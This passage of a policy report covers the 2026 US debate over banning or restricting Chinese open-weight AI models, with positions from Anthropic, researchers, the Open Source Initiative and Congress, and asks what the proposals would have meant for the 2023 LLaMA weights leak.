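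OpenAI and Google joined the signatories within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

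Amodei also doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He thought testing before release should settle such questions.

Other opponents of restrictions were more concerned about research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers. On security, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that a ban would make the models harder for Americans to examine while leaving them available to everyone else.

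By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

Congress considered narrower measures. One bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a law that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

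In November two House committees warned American companies against relying on Chinese open-weight models. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor as users of such models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees feared that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as removing Chinese telecoms equipment had.

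| Proposal in 2026 | Main concern | What it might have meant for LLaMA in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or licences for Chinese models | Competition and distillation | Nothing, because Meta is American |
| Promoting American open models | Competition with China | More encouragement to publish the weights |
| Power to block unsafe models | Dangerous releases | A block, but only if officials had judged LLaMA unsafe |
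| Mandatory safety testing | Dangerous abilities | Perhaps an exemption, because stronger models existed |
| Warning companies off Chinese models | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Nothing |

These proposals mostly concern which models people should publish or use, rather than how a developer should protect copies it shares with a few outsiders. The Senate's proposed duty of care might cover careless sharing, depending on its final wording.

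In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues argue that developers should apply stricter risk limits to open-weight models than to closed ones, because they can't rely on monitoring or restricting access after release. The same reasoning applies to a restricted release like LLaMA's, because the weights may well become public.

Any American law that restricts the publication of weights could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

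Neither the industry letter, which Meta itself signed, nor the main text of Amodei's statement mentions the LLaMA leak. These are only two documents, and others in Washington may still cite it. But neither side needed the leak as an example, because both already accepted that nobody can take back published weights. They were arguing about models that companies had chosen to publish, and a leak from a restricted release does little to show whether companies should publish them.
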